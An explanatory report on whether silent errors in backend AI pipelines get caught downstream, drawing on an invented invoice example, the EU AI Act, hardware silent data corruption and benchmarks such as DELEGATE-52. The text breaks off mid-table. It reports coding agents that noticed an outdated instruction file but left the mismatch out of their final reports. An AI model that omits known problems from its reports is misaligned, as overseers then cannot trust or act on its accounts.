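# Do errors from low-visibility backend AI automation get caught downstream?

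## The claim that later steps catch backend errors

Backend automation is the use of AI or other software to do an internal step of a process, where the output goes to another system or to staff and not directly to a customer or the public. An example is a program that reads a bank's incoming post and enters the account numbers in a database. The bank's chatbot doesn't count, because its output goes directly to customers. Backend steps usually belong to a pipeline, a chain in which each step's output is the next step's input. Everything after a given step is downstream of it, including the people who use the result or are affected by it, and everything before it is upstream.

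Much of this work is clerical. Software extracts data from documents, turning a scanned form or contract into fields such as name, date and amount. It sorts applications for school places, visas, benefits or jobs and sends each to the right desk. It codes records by giving each one an entry from a standard list, such as a diagnosis code for a hospital stay or an occupation code for a survey answer. It also summarises long files, so a caseworker reads one page instead of eighty.

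A survey of finance departments that Gartner (2025) published in November 2025 gives some idea of how common this is. Of the departments that had implemented AI, 37% used it to automate accounts payable (the handling of bills from suppliers) and 34% used it to detect errors and anomalies. The shares of all finance departments are lower, because these figures leave out departments with no AI. Some companies may well use AI both to do the work and to check it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in its Economic Index of September 2025 that customers who call Claude from their own programs use it more for coding and for office and administrative tasks than people who type into its chat window do.

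People often treat backend uses of AI as low-risk because an internal error would have to pass through several more stages before it hurt anyone, and they expect a later step, a reviewer or a user to catch it first. Whether this is true depends on details that are easier to see in a concrete case.

### An invented example: 2,000 invoices a day

Suppose a company receives 2,000 supplier invoices every working day, and a language model files each one under a cost category such as repairs, equipment, travel, software or legal fees. The category determines which department's budget the cost comes out of. It also affects the annual accounts, because the company normally counts a repair as an expense of the current year but spreads the cost of a new machine over several years.

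One day the model starts to misfile 1% of the invoices, or 20 a day, perhaps because a large supplier has changed the layout of its bills or the vendor has updated the model. The amounts are still right, and the suppliers still get their money on time. The ledger holds 420 misfiled invoices after a month of 21 working days, and 5,000 after a year of 250 working days.

These are silent errors, meaning wrong outputs that trigger no crash, warning or alert. If the model had returned a category that does not exist, the accounting software would have rejected the entry and someone would have had to look at it. But "equipment" is a valid category, so the software accepted it even though it was wrong for this invoice.

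A downstream check is any later test, review, reconciliation or reaction that could reveal an upstream error. The company has several. A clerk skims the day's entries, an accountant compares the ledger with suppliers' monthly statements, a dashboard raises an alert if the number of processed invoices drops, and a department head may complain about a budget that looks wrong.

Some of these checks compare the output with a reference, which is a separate source of the right answer, such as a checksum, a second record or a known total. The supplier's monthly statement is a good reference for amounts. If the model reads £1,400 as £1,100 and the company pays £1,100, the statement will show £300 outstanding. The statement is no use for checking categories, because the supplier doesn't know how its customer files the bill. The ledger's grand total doesn't help either, because a misfiled invoice moves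 a cost from one heading to another and leaves the total unchanged. A purchase order on which the buyer had already written the category would be a reference for this error. Whether the company's checks catch the 20 invoices therefore depends more on whether any of them compares the category with a reference than on how many checks there are.

### Who relies on the claim and who disputes it

*Navigating the AI imperative*, an opinion article on the website of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, makes the claim explicitly. It sorts corporate uses of AI into three tiers of risk. Systems that face customers or set prices, such as chatbots and automated loan underwriting, are rated "critical". Internal assistants that summarise reports or answer employees' questions are rated "moderate", and the article says a human must always review their output before anyone acts on it. AI-assisted programming,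 the optimisation of IT infrastructure and "back-end data processing" are rated "low to moderate", on the grounds that "these environments are already built to catch errors before they reach production". The article therefore considers it safe for companies to be highly experimental there. A disclaimer says the opinions are the author's and not necessarily the firm's, so the article is evidence that someone in the business holds this view, but not that Thoughtworks does.

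The reason fits programming much better than it fits data processing. The safeguards the author describes are a developer who reads the generated code and automated scanners that test it for security holes, syntax errors and breaches of coding standards before anyone merges it into the product. The author lists back-end data processing as an example but names no safeguard for it. Code is also reviewed before it is used, and close inspection is practical because a team writes the code once and runs it many times. A running data pipeline may have no such review. The misfiled invoice is in production as soon as the model files it, and if a clerk had to examine all 2,000 invoices a day as closely as a developer examines a change to a program, the company would have saved little by using the model.

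A stronger defense of the claim would rely on the checks that already surround a particular process rather than on an analogy with programming. In accounting, which had controls long before software did, separate people approve and make payments, staff reconcile accounts every month, auditors come once a year, and managers watch their budgets. Hospitals and public agencies have their own equivalents. Whether these checks find the kind of error that the model makes is then a factual question.

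A second difficulty with the tiers is that they rank a system by its place in the workflow. A model that reads income figures from payslips counts as back-end data processing, but if the figures go into a loan decision, its mistakes affect the tier the author calls critical.

Critics of the claim point out that some failures are harder to see than others. The Hitachi Research Institute distinguishes "codified" AI risks, which are slow and visible, from "silent" ones, which are slow and opaque. Its example of a codified risk is Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for misleading advice from its chatbot. The chatbot had been in service for months, but the misinformation was there in plain text. Crashes are also obvious, unlike plausible but wrong outputs. This weakens the assumption that backend use is safer, because the airline's customer could read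 the bad advice, whereas nobody outside the invoice company ever sees a cost category.

Others worry that errors spread too fast and that no one can see the whole system. In Columbia Engineering's *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, a systems researcher recalls problems that spread through a network faster than anyone could work out what was happening. It recommends recording what changed, when, which AI agent changed it and who relied on the change next, because without that record even basic troubleshooting becomes impossible. Faisal Hoque's *AI's butterfly effect* argues that the systems in a chain of failures often belong to different departments, and that no person or group can see all the connections. At the invoice company, the team that runs the model may not know that the tax department uses its categories.

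Models have improved quickly, but they may not soon make so few errors that downstream checks stop mattering. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported in March on research that found the reliability of AI agents improving more slowly than their capability. A model that can do harder tasks may still get easy ones wrong, and at 2,000 invoices a day, even an error rate of one in a thousand leaves two wrong records daily.

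The statements on both sides are based on judgement and professional experience. They explain how errors could be caught or could escape, but do not establish how often either happens.

### A related idea in EU law

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule that looks, at first sight, like an official version of the claim. The Act places its heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, among them those for uses listed in its Annex III, which covers eight areas such as employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. Article 6(3) then lets a provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, take a listed system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May 2026, explain when this is possible. The provider must intend the system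 for at least one of these roles:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Act's examples of narrow procedural tasks could also describe backend automation: turning unstructured data into structured data, classifying incoming documents and detecting duplicates. The Commission adds the example of a visa office system that converts scanned papers into text, files them in fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. That system could be exempt, provided it does not rank or hide documents, label some as more useful than others or suggest next steps.

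Article 6(3) exempts a system because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption doesn't depend on anyone finding the system's mistakes, so it would be unfair to cite it as an endorsement of the claim that later steps catch errors. Brittney Mollman and Matthew Hafter, two lawyers quoted in Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), describe the test as whether the system is "organizing the record, or shaping the judgment".

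The draft's position on human involvement goes against the claim. A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, and a person in the process cannot change that purpose. The European Commission writes that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. People's role may help to show that the task is procedural or preparatory, but only that. Review counts only for systems that look for patterns in past decisions, and the Commission wants that review to be "meaningful and comprehensive", which means the reviewer has to consider the material behind the original assessment together with the system's output.

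In the draft, the Commission also assesses several AI components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual case, even if one of them would be exempt on its own. The same applies to linked AI agents. A procedural component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. So the payslip reader that supplies a credit-scoring model could not be exempt merely because another component does the scoring.

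Sorting is not always exempt either. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses. Under the draft, filing school applications by the grade applied for can be procedural, but scoring or ranking applicants cannot, because it is a value judgement.

The conditions describe what a provider intends a system to do, which leaves open what happens when it makes a silent error. If the visa office's system mistakenly files a decisive letter under "translations", the officer may never read it, and the effect on the applicant is the same as if the system had been designed to hide it. The Commission accepts that a system that meets a condition may be treated as posing no significant risk "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". The safeguards it describes are mostly administrative. The provider assesses its own system, documents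 the reasoning and registers the system in an EU database, and the authorities can later re-examine the classification and impose penalties.

None of this is settled law. In the general principles part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses will in any case apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026 after an amendment postponed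 the rules. The invoice model needs no exemption, because filing supplier bills is not an Annex III use. For most ordinary backend automation, the organisation that runs it still judges whether errors will come to light.

### The six premises

To get from "this step is internal" to "its errors do little harm because someone will catch them", an organisation has to assume more than it usually writes down. The argument has six premises:

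1. A wrong output shows some sign of being wrong.
2. A person who reviews it recognises the error.
3. Several imperfect checks together catch what one misses.
4. Automated monitoring notices what nobody reviews.
5. Those who receive or suffer the result report it.
6. Discovery comes before serious harm, and someone repairs every copy.

A restaurant bill filed under "legal fees" looks wrong, but someone who sees only the ledger can't tell that a pump replacement filed under "equipment" belongs under "repairs". Even when an entry looks wrong, the clerk skimming the ledger has to notice it. Researchers have measured how often people notice errors by asking them to inspect spreadsheets that contain known ones.

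The premise about several checks depends on the errors that pass one check being no harder for the next to catch than the rest were. If the clerk finds half of the day's 20 misfiled invoices and the accountant finds half of the remaining ten, five survive. But if the clerk missed those ten because they look right, the accountant may find none of them, and all ten survive.

Automated monitoring covers every invoice but measures only particular quantities. A monitor that counts invoices will show 2,000 going in and 2,000 coming out. One that tracks the share of each category will show a shift of at most one percentage point, which may well be smaller than the ordinary difference between a Monday and a Friday. Among the people at the end of the pipeline, suppliers have been paid and have no reason to complain. The head of a department charged with someone else's costs does have a reason, if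 the sums are large enough to stand out. If that complaint comes after three months, there are already 1,260 misfiled invoices. Correcting the ones in the complaint leaves the others in place, along with any budgets, forecasts and tax filings based on them.

The premises do not all do the same job. Human review, combined checks, monitoring and reports from those affected are alternative routes to discovery, and a given error needs only one of them to work. It is therefore no refutation of the claim that reviewers miss a great deal, since monitoring or a complaint might still do the job. But every route needs something to work with: either the output shows a sign of being wrong or there is a reference to compare it with. (A supplier who complains of underpayment has a reference too, namely its own books.) And discovery by any route achieves little unless it comes in time and leads to a full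 repair. In short form:

- an error is caught if (it shows a sign or a reference exists) and (review or combined checks or monitoring or a report picks it up);
- an error is made good if it is caught, and in time, and everywhere it went.

Let *s* be the share of errors that show a sign or have a reference, *d* the share of those that at least one route discovers, and *t* the share of the discovered errors that someone repairs in time and in every copy. The share of all errors that are fully repaired in time is then *s* × *d* × *t*. If half of the errors are recognisable in principle, the routes together find 80% of those, and 80% of the discovered errors are repaired completely and in time, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, or about six of the day's 20 invoices. These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the result cannot exceed the smallest of the three shares, so adding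 reviewers does not help with errors that no reviewer could recognise.

The best defence of the claim is that software errors tend to come in patterns, so finding one can expose the rest. If each misfiled invoice has only a 2% chance of being recognised, independently of the others, and 100 accumulate in a five-day week, the chance that somebody recognises at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Even very weak checks could then be enough. This defence depends on two conditions. First, whoever finds the invoice has to look for the cause, although it is quicker to correct the entry and carry on. Second, each invoice must really have a 2% chance of being recognised. If the whole pattern consists of pump repairs that look exactly like equipment purchases, and no purchase order records the difference, the chance of recognising any of them is zero, however many there are.

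The claim also differs from the simpler defence that the errors would not matter even if nobody ever found them. That is surely true for some backend steps, and 20 invoices under the wrong heading may not matter in a company that makes no decisions by category. But that defence depends on the consequences of errors in the particular step, whether or not there are checks downstream.

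## Hardware that computes wrong answers without warning

Computer chips are a good place to test the first premise, that a wrong output shows some sign of being wrong. The product of two numbers has one correct answer, whereas two accountants may disagree about whether a pump belongs under "repairs" or "equipment". When hardware computes, stores or transmits a wrong value without any alert, engineers call it silent data corruption. It is the clearest case of a silent error because it doesn't involve vague instructions or ambiguous documents.

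### How a processor gets a calculation wrong

A processor contains several cores, each of which carries out instructions one after another. To multiply two numbers, a core sends them as ones and zeros from its registers (small stores inside the core) to a multiplication circuit. After about a nanosecond, the circuit's output settles into the pattern for the product. The core copies that pattern into another register and goes on to the next instruction.

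If one transistor in a core's multiplication circuit switches slightly too slowly, most products are still correct, because they don't depend on that transistor or the signal still arrives in time. For a few pairs of numbers, the core copies the output before one of the bits has settled, so the register holds a wrong number. Processors raise errors only for particular conditions, such as a division by zero or a memory address that the program may not use. A wrong product isn't one of these conditions, and the core couldn't recognise it without getting the right product from somewhere else.

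Error-correcting memory, which most servers have, doesn't catch a processor's wrong answers. When a number arrives, the memory hardware computes a few check bits from it and stores them alongside. When a program reads the number back, the hardware repeats the computation and compares the results. The standard version can correct one flipped bit and detect two. This protects a number that changes while it is in memory, but if the number was already wrong when it arrived, the hardware computes check bits that match the wrong number. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason the usual protections work poorly against faulty processors. Another is that some checksum programs rely heavily on vector instructions (which process several numbers at once), and these are among the instructions that defective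 processors get wrong.

Some chips that compute wrong answers are defective from the start but pass the factory's tests, according to the blog Computer Architecture Today. Others wear out or differ slightly from their neighbours in timing. Most software isn't designed to handle these faults. In *Cores that don't count*, a paper from Google, Govindaraju (2021) writes that system software implicitly treats computers as "fail-stop", meaning that a broken machine stops instead of continuing with wrong results.

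### How the faults came to light

Google discovered the problem when a large data-analysis pipeline started to give wrong answers. The investigation found that a recent, correct change to a low-level software library had made the servers use some rare instructions more often, and a small number of servers executed those instructions incorrectly. Google calls cores that behave like this "mercurial". *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post that quotes the Google paper at length, gives the frequency as "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines". Google did not publish the exact rate, for business reasons.

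In one of Google's examples, a core made a mistake whenever it encrypted data and a matching mistake when it decrypted. A sensible test, such as encrypting a file and decrypting it again on that core, would have missed the fault because it returned the original file. Decrypting the same file on any other core produced gibberish.

Facebook, now Meta, began investigating silent corruption in 2018 and had identified hundreds of faulty processors by 2021. Its 2021 paper, which *Unreliability At Scale* also quotes, traces one case from symptom to cause. A program that decompressed stored files first computed each file's size, and if the size was zero, it had nothing to write. On one machine, the computation occasionally returned zero for a file that wasn't empty, so the program skipped the file and carried on. Downstream, an application that kept a list of the compressed files could no longer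 recover some of them.

Engineers from several teams then logged every step on every machine until they narrowed the problem to one host. That host's logs were clean, and it showed no symptoms of failure. They eventually found that core 59 of its processor returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ every time, instead of 156. The same core correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². Cutting the program that reproduced the fault from 430,000 lines to 60 took a good deal more work.

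The list of files exposed the fault because it showed which files should exist. If the core had returned a size only slightly too small, the program might have cut off the end of a file, and the list would still have looked complete.

Meta now looks for bad processors directly. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares two of its methods: Fleetscanner, which tests machines while they are out of production, and Ripple, which runs tests alongside normal work. Ripple's tests mostly use bit patterns for which engineers know the right result. Harish Dixit of Meta told Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, that testing in production would detect 70% of the fleet's corruptions within 15 days. Only the out-of-production tests, which a machine goes through about once every six months, could find the others. The 70% is presumably a share of the corruptions Meta can find,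 since nobody can count the ones it can't.

The most precise figures come from Alibaba's cloud business, where Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer. They found 3.61 faulty processors per ten thousand, or about one in 2,800. Computer Architecture Today gives a much higher rate, one in a thousand, for the big data-centre companies as a group. Tests before the machines went into service caught 90% of the faulty processors Wang and colleagues counted, and Alibaba's quarterly tests caught the rest. The true rate is probably higher, because the engineers also found some faulty processors that the test programs could not detect.

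Alibaba first suspected its processors because some servers reported more errors than others. In two cases, the fault went unnoticed only until software first checked a result. In one, a storage application kept finding that customers' data didn't match its checksum, and after weeks of work the engineers discovered that the data was fine but a faulty processor was miscalculating the checksum. In the other, a program stopped at an assertion, a line of code that checks a condition that must be true.

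Whether a person would notice a wrong number depends on its type. Computers store a decimal number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two, and the faults mostly changed digits of the fraction. In the common 64-bit format, 99.9% of the wrong results were off by less than 0.02%, which is less than 20 pence on a payment of £1,000. No reader would spot that, and an automatic test for results outside a plausible range would have trouble catching it too. Errors in whole numbers were often larger, with 40.2% of the wrong 32-bit integers off by more than 100%. Someone who knows roughly what to expect can notice an error that large, but only if they see the number.

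Heat matters as well. One processor made a particular error only above 59°C, well within its normal working range, and days of testing at lower temperatures found nothing. A processor can therefore pass testing and still make errors later, when a heavier load heats it up. In a later article, *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, Wang and Zhang still describe the existing strategies against such faults as inefficient.

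### Checksums and what they compare

Storage engineers have dealt with silent corruption for longer, and they have a better tool for detecting it. The simplest version is to write known data, read it back and look for differences. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ran a small program that did this on about 3,500 of its computers. *Silent Corruptions* (Kelemen, 2007) reported about 1,000 incidents on some 170 machines in 41 petabytes of traffic, or roughly one incident for every 41 terabytes. Two to five more came in every day, so totals from later in the year will differ.

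Some incidents were single- or double-bit errors, usually from bad memory chips. In others, a 64-kilobyte block contained old data, or part of a file had turned into zeros. Bernd Panzer-Steindel of CERN concluded that the error rates were at the 10⁻⁷ level "but with complicated patterns" (quoted in Daly, 2018).

Real data isn't known in advance, so a program can check it for damage by using a checksum, a short number computed from the data by a fixed rule. If the rule is to add up the digits, the account number 4712 has the checksum 14, and the program stores both. If the disk later returns 4772, the digits add up to 20, and the mismatch reveals the damage even though 4772 is a plausible account number. Adding digits is a poor rule because 4172 also gives 14, so real systems use rules that take account of position.

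A checksum makes a silent error visible by providing a record of the data from before the damage to compare against. The record need not be a full copy, so it takes few resources. But it can only reveal changes made after someone computed the checksum, so it won't catch an account number that a clerk typed incorrectly in the first place.

The largest of the early studies, *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008), used checksums to count corruption that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. It covered 1.53 million disks over 41 months, in systems made by the storage company NetApp. These systems store a checksum with every 4-kilobyte block and verify it at every read. About 400,000 blocks failed the check, all on just 3,855 disks. Corruption affected 0.86% of the cheaper "nearline" disks, compared with 0.065% of the enterprise disks.

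The typical affected disk had three mismatches, the worst had 33,000, and 1% of the affected disks accounted for more than half the total. In one system 92 disks developed mismatches, far too many for coincidence, so a shared part such as an adapter was probably corrupting data on its way to all of them. Most mismatches were detected within a minute of another one. These findings give some support to the defence that errors come in patterns and that discovering one can expose many others.

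A checksum only helps if something reads the data, and much stored data sits untouched for months. NetApp's systems "scrub" their disks about once every two weeks on average, reading every block and verifying its checksum. Scrubbing found 49% of the mismatches on nearline disks and 73% of those on enterprise disks. About 8% of the nearline mismatches turned up when the system needed the corrupt block to rebuild lost data from the remaining disks.

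Checksums miss some errors. A disk occasionally reports that it has written a block when it hasn't, which leaves the old block in place with its old, matching checksum. To catch this, the system also records which file and position each block belongs to and checks that record when a program reads the file. Scrubbing cannot make this check. It can only compare the blocks with their parity, a combination of several disks' data from which the system can rebuild a missing block. If every checksum is valid but the parity doesn't match, the scrub recalculates the parity from the blocks. If a block was stale, this repair would make the parity match the wrong data.

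In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark drew a general rule from problems of this kind. Suppose a program sends a file from one computer to another across several links. Each link can verify that data arrived as it was sent, but the file can still be damaged on a disk, in memory or inside a machine between two links. Only comparing the file at its destination with the original covers the whole route. Checks on individual links can save time by catching errors early, but they can't replace that comparison.

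The paper describes a network in which every link had its own checksum, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But a fault in one of the machines joining the links swapped neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes while the machine copied data internally, where no checksum applied. Over repeated transfers, the fault damaged an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts.

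The end-to-end argument works for copying, where the output should equal the input. A calculation's output is supposed to differ from its input, so a checksum of the input can't confirm it. Meta's file sizes had no such reference to be checked against. The equivalent check for a calculation is to repeat it on different hardware and compare the results. Some processors have pairs of cores that do this. Wang and colleagues consider the overhead of duplication too high for every application when so few processors are faulty, and suggest it for a few critical applications.

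### Training a model on faulty hardware

Training a large language model takes so many calculations, on thousands of chips over weeks or months, that even rare faults will occur. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. Meta recorded six such incidents in a 54-day training run, or one every nine days, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026). That is close to Google's estimate, although Meta could count only the incidents that someone noticed.

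Training repeats the same step many times. In each step's forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of text, and a number called the loss measures how bad they are. In the backward pass, the chips compute a gradient for each of the model's parameters, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. The training program then adjusts all the parameters. A wrong value can therefore affect only the step in which it occurs, or it can enter the parameters and influence every later step. Nobody has a reference for the correct parameter values, and the loss fluctuates even when the hardware is working correctly.

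Ma and colleagues (2025) trained language models on machines that a production data centre had found to be faulty. According to Altenbernd and colleagues' summary, the corruption silently pushed models towards different final parameters, and the loss sometimes jumped during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Ma and colleagues also added checksums to the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work, but they mostly detected nothing, which suggests that the faults were in another part of the chips.

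Faulty machines are hard to control, so other researchers inject faults on purpose. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a model with 60 million parameters. Most of the flips left the loss close to normal after 1,000 steps. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that holds the power of two, had a measurable effect. The worst caused the calculation to return "not a number", a special value that spreads quickly but is easy to spot. Flips in the fraction, where Alibaba's faulty processors made most of their errors, had no noticeable effect. If AI chips fail in a similar way, which neither study establishes, most real corruptions would do little harm to training.

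Even so, the parameters drifted from their correct values in every run. The researchers could tell because they had a fault-free run to compare with, identical even in the order of the training text. A company training a large model has no fault-free run to compare with.

Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the backward pass did by far the most harm. These faults could raise the overall size of the gradient from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, whereas faults in the forward pass had limited and usually brief effects. Xia and colleagues agree about the backward pass but find one exception in the forward pass. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time, in 1% of training steps, on two models with fewer than 140 million parameters. Faults in most parts of the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training went on. Faults in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers that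 determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely moved the loss at first but left it furthest from normal at the end of training.

The two results may be compatible. Xia and colleagues measured how much the final loss varied between healthy runs, which was less than 0.0005 for one model, and treated anything larger as damage. In the other study, healthy runs with different starting values varied by about 0.006, which could have hidden a small lasting effect. But if the finding about queries and keys is right, relying on the loss to reveal corruption is risky, because the faults with the most lasting effect are among those that disturb the loss least when they occur.

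Both groups propose defences based on these patterns. Altenbernd and colleagues look for unusual changes to the parameters and repeat the latest training step when they find one. TrainSDC, the system from Xia and colleagues, computes the queries and keys twice and compares compact fingerprints of the two results. For the rest of the forward pass, it compares each machine with the median of the others, which are running the same model at the same time.

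TrainSDC protects the backward pass by scaling gradients up so that more of their exponent bits are ones. Small gradients have mostly zeros in these bits, and flipping bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ. A flip in bit 5 therefore makes a gradient about four billion times too large. Flipping a 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor, but a gradient that is much too small does little damage.

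In tests on models with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, TrainSDC kept training close to a fault-free run, even when faults were so frequent that unprotected training broke down. It slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%, far less than repeating every computation would. Its main weakness is that it relies on faults being temporary. If a chip makes the same mistake both times, as Meta's core 59 did with 1.1⁵³, the two fingerprints will match.

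Once a model is in daily use, its parameters no longer change, so a passing fault normally affects only the answer in progress. But studies that Altenbernd and colleagues cite found that random bit flips can still noticeably degrade a language model's output, and that larger models are no more resistant than smaller ones.

At the invoice company, a wrong multiplication or a software fault in the program that serves the model might move a pump repair from "repairs" to "equipment". Many such errors would change nothing, because the right category would still score highest. The rest would be found only by comparison. If the hardware is at fault, running the same invoice through the same model on a healthy machine will give a different answer. This comparison won't reveal a misreading by the model itself, because both machines will return "equipment".

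## AI outputs that are wrong but look right

A language model can misread a document even when the hardware is working properly. Its mistakes are usually harder to spot than those of ordinary software, because the two respond differently to input they can't handle.

Suppose a smudge on a scanned invoice hides one digit of the date, so that it reads "3?/10/2026". An ordinary program that converts text into dates has no rule for the question mark, so it stops with an error message and someone has to look at the invoice. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from those most likely to come next. Some token is always the most likely, even when the digit is unreadable, so the model may return 30/10/2026 or 31/10/2026. The accounting software will accept either because both are real dates. The same flexibility makes models useful for messy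 documents.

Developers often force a model's answer into a fixed format, for instance by blocking every token that would break the required structure. This guarantees that the format is right, but the content can still be wrong. It can also remove a warning sign. For example, a model that must choose one of five cost categories can't answer "illegible" unless that is one of the options.

In *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit Word documents, one agent made an error much like the misfiled invoice. It was supposed to make a plain scatter chart, which has the code −4169, but it set the chart type to 74, the code for a scatter chart with lines and markers. Because 74 is a real code, a check that the code exists would have passed it. Other agents unpacked the document, edited the files inside and packed it up again, which can damage it. Word may then refuse to open the document,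 which is obvious, or it may silently discard the edits.

### Whether models report their doubts

Models sometimes report that they are unsure, but a pipeline can't depend on it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents working from an outdated instruction file. In one case Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, often noted during its work that the project's layout no longer matched the file. Only one final report mentioned the mismatch, and it didn't name the affected folder. The agents could work around the problem and deliver a working fix, but the wrong instruction stayed in the file for the next session.

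A warning can also get lost between two agents. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), agents answered questions by searching the web themselves or having a second agent do it. When a website refused access, agents working alone answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52% to 54% when a second agent did the searching. The second agent passed on only its final answer, so the first had no information about which source had failed. The paper suggests this may explain part of the gap.

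*What to Format and How* (2026) tested models on document formatting. Asking a model to check its finished output made no difference or made the results slightly worse, because the model tended to find faults in correct formatting and "fix" them. Repeating a step that had visibly failed did improve some models' results. The test included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer the newest models, and formatting is a narrow task.

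### Documents that should come back unchanged

Measuring silent errors on realistic documents is laborious because someone has to know what the right output would have been. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoid this problem in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark published in April in which a model has to make an edit and then reverse it. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original document, so the original serves as the reference.

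One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the second is to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. The model receives each instruction in a new session, with no memory of the last. Philippe Laban told VentureBeat that the models have no indication of whether they are making an edit or reversing one.

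The benchmark has 310 such work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of instructions, and several "distractor" files on related subjects that the model doesn't need. The main experiment tested 19 models from six companies over ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions.

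A separate program for each field then compared the result with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it.

After 20 interactions, the average score was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4. These were the best models in the test, and their average loss was 25%, compared with 50% across all 19 models. The score gives more weight to some parts of a document than to others, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

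The method can't show whether the edit or its reversal went wrong. It could also give a high score to a model that only partly completes an edit, because a partial edit is easier to reverse. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual steps to see how often models left edits incomplete. The models carried out 94% of the steps at least in part, but about 17% only in part, so the scores may be slightly too high. The method also doesn't compare models with people, who would remember the edit they had just made, unlike a model in a new session.

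### Rare but large errors

If the 25% loss built up smoothly over 20 interactions, a document would get slightly worse each time, losing about 1.4% of its remaining content per interaction (0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986).

Individual runs looked quite different, with the document coming back almost perfect from many round trips and then losing 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and such failures accounted for 80% or more of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no critical failures in 62% of its runs. Averaged over all its runs, it lost 19.2 points per run to them, or about 50 points for each run that had any. The better models differed mainly in having these failures later and less often.

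This pattern makes short trials misleading. Only 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip. A company that tested ten documents for one round trip each would have a 51% chance (0.935¹⁰) of seeing no critical failures, and might reasonably conclude that the model was safe to use. Spot checks have the same weakness. When the damage is concentrated in a few documents, most spot checks find an undamaged one, whereas if every document had lost a little, a careful look at any of them would reveal the problem.

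Because the failures are large, they are easier to notice for anyone who compares the document before and after each step. VentureBeat therefore concludes that people should review the work during the process, not only at the end. Laban recommends building applications around short, transparent tasks.

But a large error can be hard to notice. Laban and colleagues separated missing content from content that was present but wrong. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Someone can detect missing ledger entries by counting them, but counting won't reveal a wrong amount.

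The analysis of missing content covered only 38 of the 52 fields. If the same split between missing and altered content held for all 52, altered content would account for about 25 of the 85 points GPT-4o lost and about 20 of the 27 points Claude Opus 4.6 lost. Most of the improvement between the two models would then be in missing content, which is easier to notice.

Another AI model isn't a dependable judge of the damage. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely damaged documents matched their originals, then compared its ratings with scores from their own programs. The rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it fell to 0.47 for documents of about the right length. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked similar to the originals on the surface. GPT-5.4 missed a lot even with the original to compare against, so a reference is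 of limited use without a precise method of comparison.

Damage from earlier steps rarely stopped later ones. In round trips that ended with a score below 20%, earlier errors made the instruction impossible to follow in only 8% of steps. The model carried out all or part of the instruction in 82% of them.

### Tools, document length and distractor files

Laban and colleagues varied the conditions to see what made the damage worse. The table gives GPT-5.4's scores.

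| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
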